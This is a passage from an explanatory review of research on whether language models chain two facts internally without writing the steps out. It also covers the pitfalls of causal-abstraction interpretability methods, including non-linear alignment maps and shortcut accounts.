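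Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary web text. When the passage stated the year directly, every model in the main comparison scored at least 99.1 per cent. On the two-step version, all of them stayed within 5 points of chance except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50 per cent. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated text separated the sentences.

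A score of 50 per cent could mean that a model solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest, since 0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5. It could also mean that the model usually ruled out one of the three years and guessed between the other two, without following the link. Answers alone cannot distinguish these explanations. They also cannot show whether the models failed to identify Ann or identified her but failed to use her birth year.

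These models are small by current standards and had no further training to follow instructions or reason. Larger models may well pass. Still, the result shows, as Gu and colleagues' four-step questions did, that a model can recall individual facts without reliably chaining them.

### Two steps from memory

Most research on two-step reasoning that a model doesn't write out concerns facts recalled from training, not facts in a passage, so the results may not apply to reading comprehension. A model can look back at a fact in the passage from any layer, but it recalls a fact from the weights of particular layers. When it relies on recall, it may therefore identify the bridge entity too late to use the layers that could supply the second fact.

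Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They first tested whether mentioning him indirectly, through his song, increased the model's internal recall of him. They then tested whether stronger recall led the model to make better use of its stored information about his mother.

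The evidence was strong for the first step but only moderate for the second and for the whole chain. For some types of relation, the models used the two-step route on more than 80 per cent of prompts. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

A model might also have seen the song and the mother's name together in its training data, and could then answer without identifying Wonder. The same researchers tried to exclude such shortcuts in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet then combined the facts successfully in only 8.4 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 7.6 per cent. The type of bridge made an enormous difference:

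| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall figures are very close to those for questions with a year as the bridge, so questions with a country as the bridge must make up very little of the dataset. A different mix of questions would have produced a very different average. Both models date from 2024. They are closed, so the researchers could judge them only by their answers.

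Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, looked inside two open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B. Llama3 correctly answered 609 (59 per cent) of the 1,029 two-step questions for which it knew both facts. This doesn't mean that it reasons better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the types of question differ. Liu and colleagues also sorted the questions only by whether the model could answer the full question and its parts, so a model could still reach some answers by a shortcut.

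They mainly studied the order in which entities appear. On a simple account of multi-hop reasoning, the network identifies the bridge in its lower layers and the answer in higher ones. To test this, they copied an internal state into a different prompt and checked which entity the model then wrote. On two-step questions, the bridge appeared before the answer, as the account predicts. But on four-step questions, Llama3's final answer was readable at the last word of the question from layer 4.24 on average, while the first bridge was readable at the subject only from layer 5.61.

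GPT-J's averages for four-step questions don't show this reversal. Its final answer appeared at layer 9.47, after all the bridges, though those averages cover only 42 questions. For Llama3, disrupting the early states at the end of the question affected the answer much less than disrupting those at the subject, so the early trace of the answer may have contributed little to the model's output.

Liu and colleagues also describe a 2024 paper, *Hopping Too Late*, in which Biran and colleagues improved performance on multi-hop questions by copying states from later layers back into earlier ones. The title suggests that the model finds the bridge entity, but only after the layers that could have used it.

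In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace a similar failure in a small, eight-layer network they trained themselves. The network learned invented facts linking abstract symbols, so outside knowledge could not affect the results. They divided the facts into two groups and trained the network on all the facts individually, but built its two-step training questions from the first group only.

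The network learned to answer new two-step questions from the first group perfectly. It also improved on questions whose first fact came from the second group. But it stayed near chance when the second fact came from that group, even though it could recall that fact when asked for it alone.

By the fifth layer, the researchers could clearly read the bridge entity from the network's internal state. To test whether this state mattered, they replaced it with a state for the same entity taken from a different fact. As training went on, the network more often answered correctly after the replacement, while random noise in the same place lowered accuracy. The network was therefore forming the bridge consistently, even from facts it had never seen combined.

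The network failed in its upper layers. For a question about a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer, and the upper layers only had to convert it into output. The upper layers had learned to look up a second fact from a bridge entity only for facts that appeared in the two-step training questions. When the researchers trained them to do this with the remaining facts, performance improved substantially. An evaluator who only probed this network for the bridge entity would have wrongly concluded that it could complete the two-step reasoning.

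### When the matching does the work

Causal abstraction depends on matching variables to a network's internal states, and that step is open to abuse. Networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of neurons. A release date, for example, may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns to recombine a layer's numbers so that each variable has its own part. The recombination is linear: each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones.

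The method adjusts the weights until swaps produce the outputs that the causal model predicts. In other words, it trains the match to succeed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens without the linear restriction. They prove that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted, as texts can.
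- No two inputs produce the same internal state in any layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a different state, the state identifies the whole passage and question. A complicated enough map can then calculate the second film's date from that state, even if the network never does. After a swap, the map can select whichever state makes the network give the required answer, so the reasoning is in the map that the evaluator supplied.

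Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose one. With non-linear maps, untrained Pythia models with random weights and 31 to 410 million parameters matched this algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps. Even after training, the two smallest models could not do the task.

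One reply is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps on the largest model, the match broadly followed the model's accuracy and became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained. One reason to expect linear storage is that later layers can easily read information in that form. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found non-linear storage in small networks trained to repeat sequences.

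Sutter and colleagues accept that linear maps may be sensible when there is reason to expect the network to store information linearly, but they know of no principle for deciding how complex a map may be. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. An evaluator can check for this by running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as well as the trained model, the score is not evidence of what the model has learned.

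The other reply is to test the match on new inputs. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than where the network stores their order. For the film question, the evaluator could fit the match on one set of films and dates and test it on another set with different wording. This is a stronger test than an ordinary hidden test set, which would contain the same kinds of names and phrases as the training data. It still can't prove that the account is right, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some map matches perfectly on every possible input, even if that map is hard to learn.

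### More than one account of the same network

Even a well-tested match may not be unique. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) showing that many algorithms can fit the same network. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a circuit with this problem, which can also arise with the film question. Suppose a network stores only the comparison word and its final answer. Those two states are enough to work out which film is older. If the word is "later" and the answer is *Blind Shaft*, the older film is *The Mask of Fu Manchu*. A map that combines the two states could therefore appear to reveal a variable for the older film, although the network has no separate state for it.

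In one account, the network identifies the older film and then applies the comparison word, while in the other it produces the answer directly. The answer depends on the two dates and the comparison word in both cases, so an evaluator applying the relevance condition does not need to choose between the two accounts.

The choice matters when one of the accounts is a shortcut. A network that looks for a year beginning with 19 would pass the control swap to 1950. It would also pass the swap to 2010 if it happened to choose *Blind Shaft* when neither year fitted, and in that case only the swap to 1899 would reveal the shortcut.
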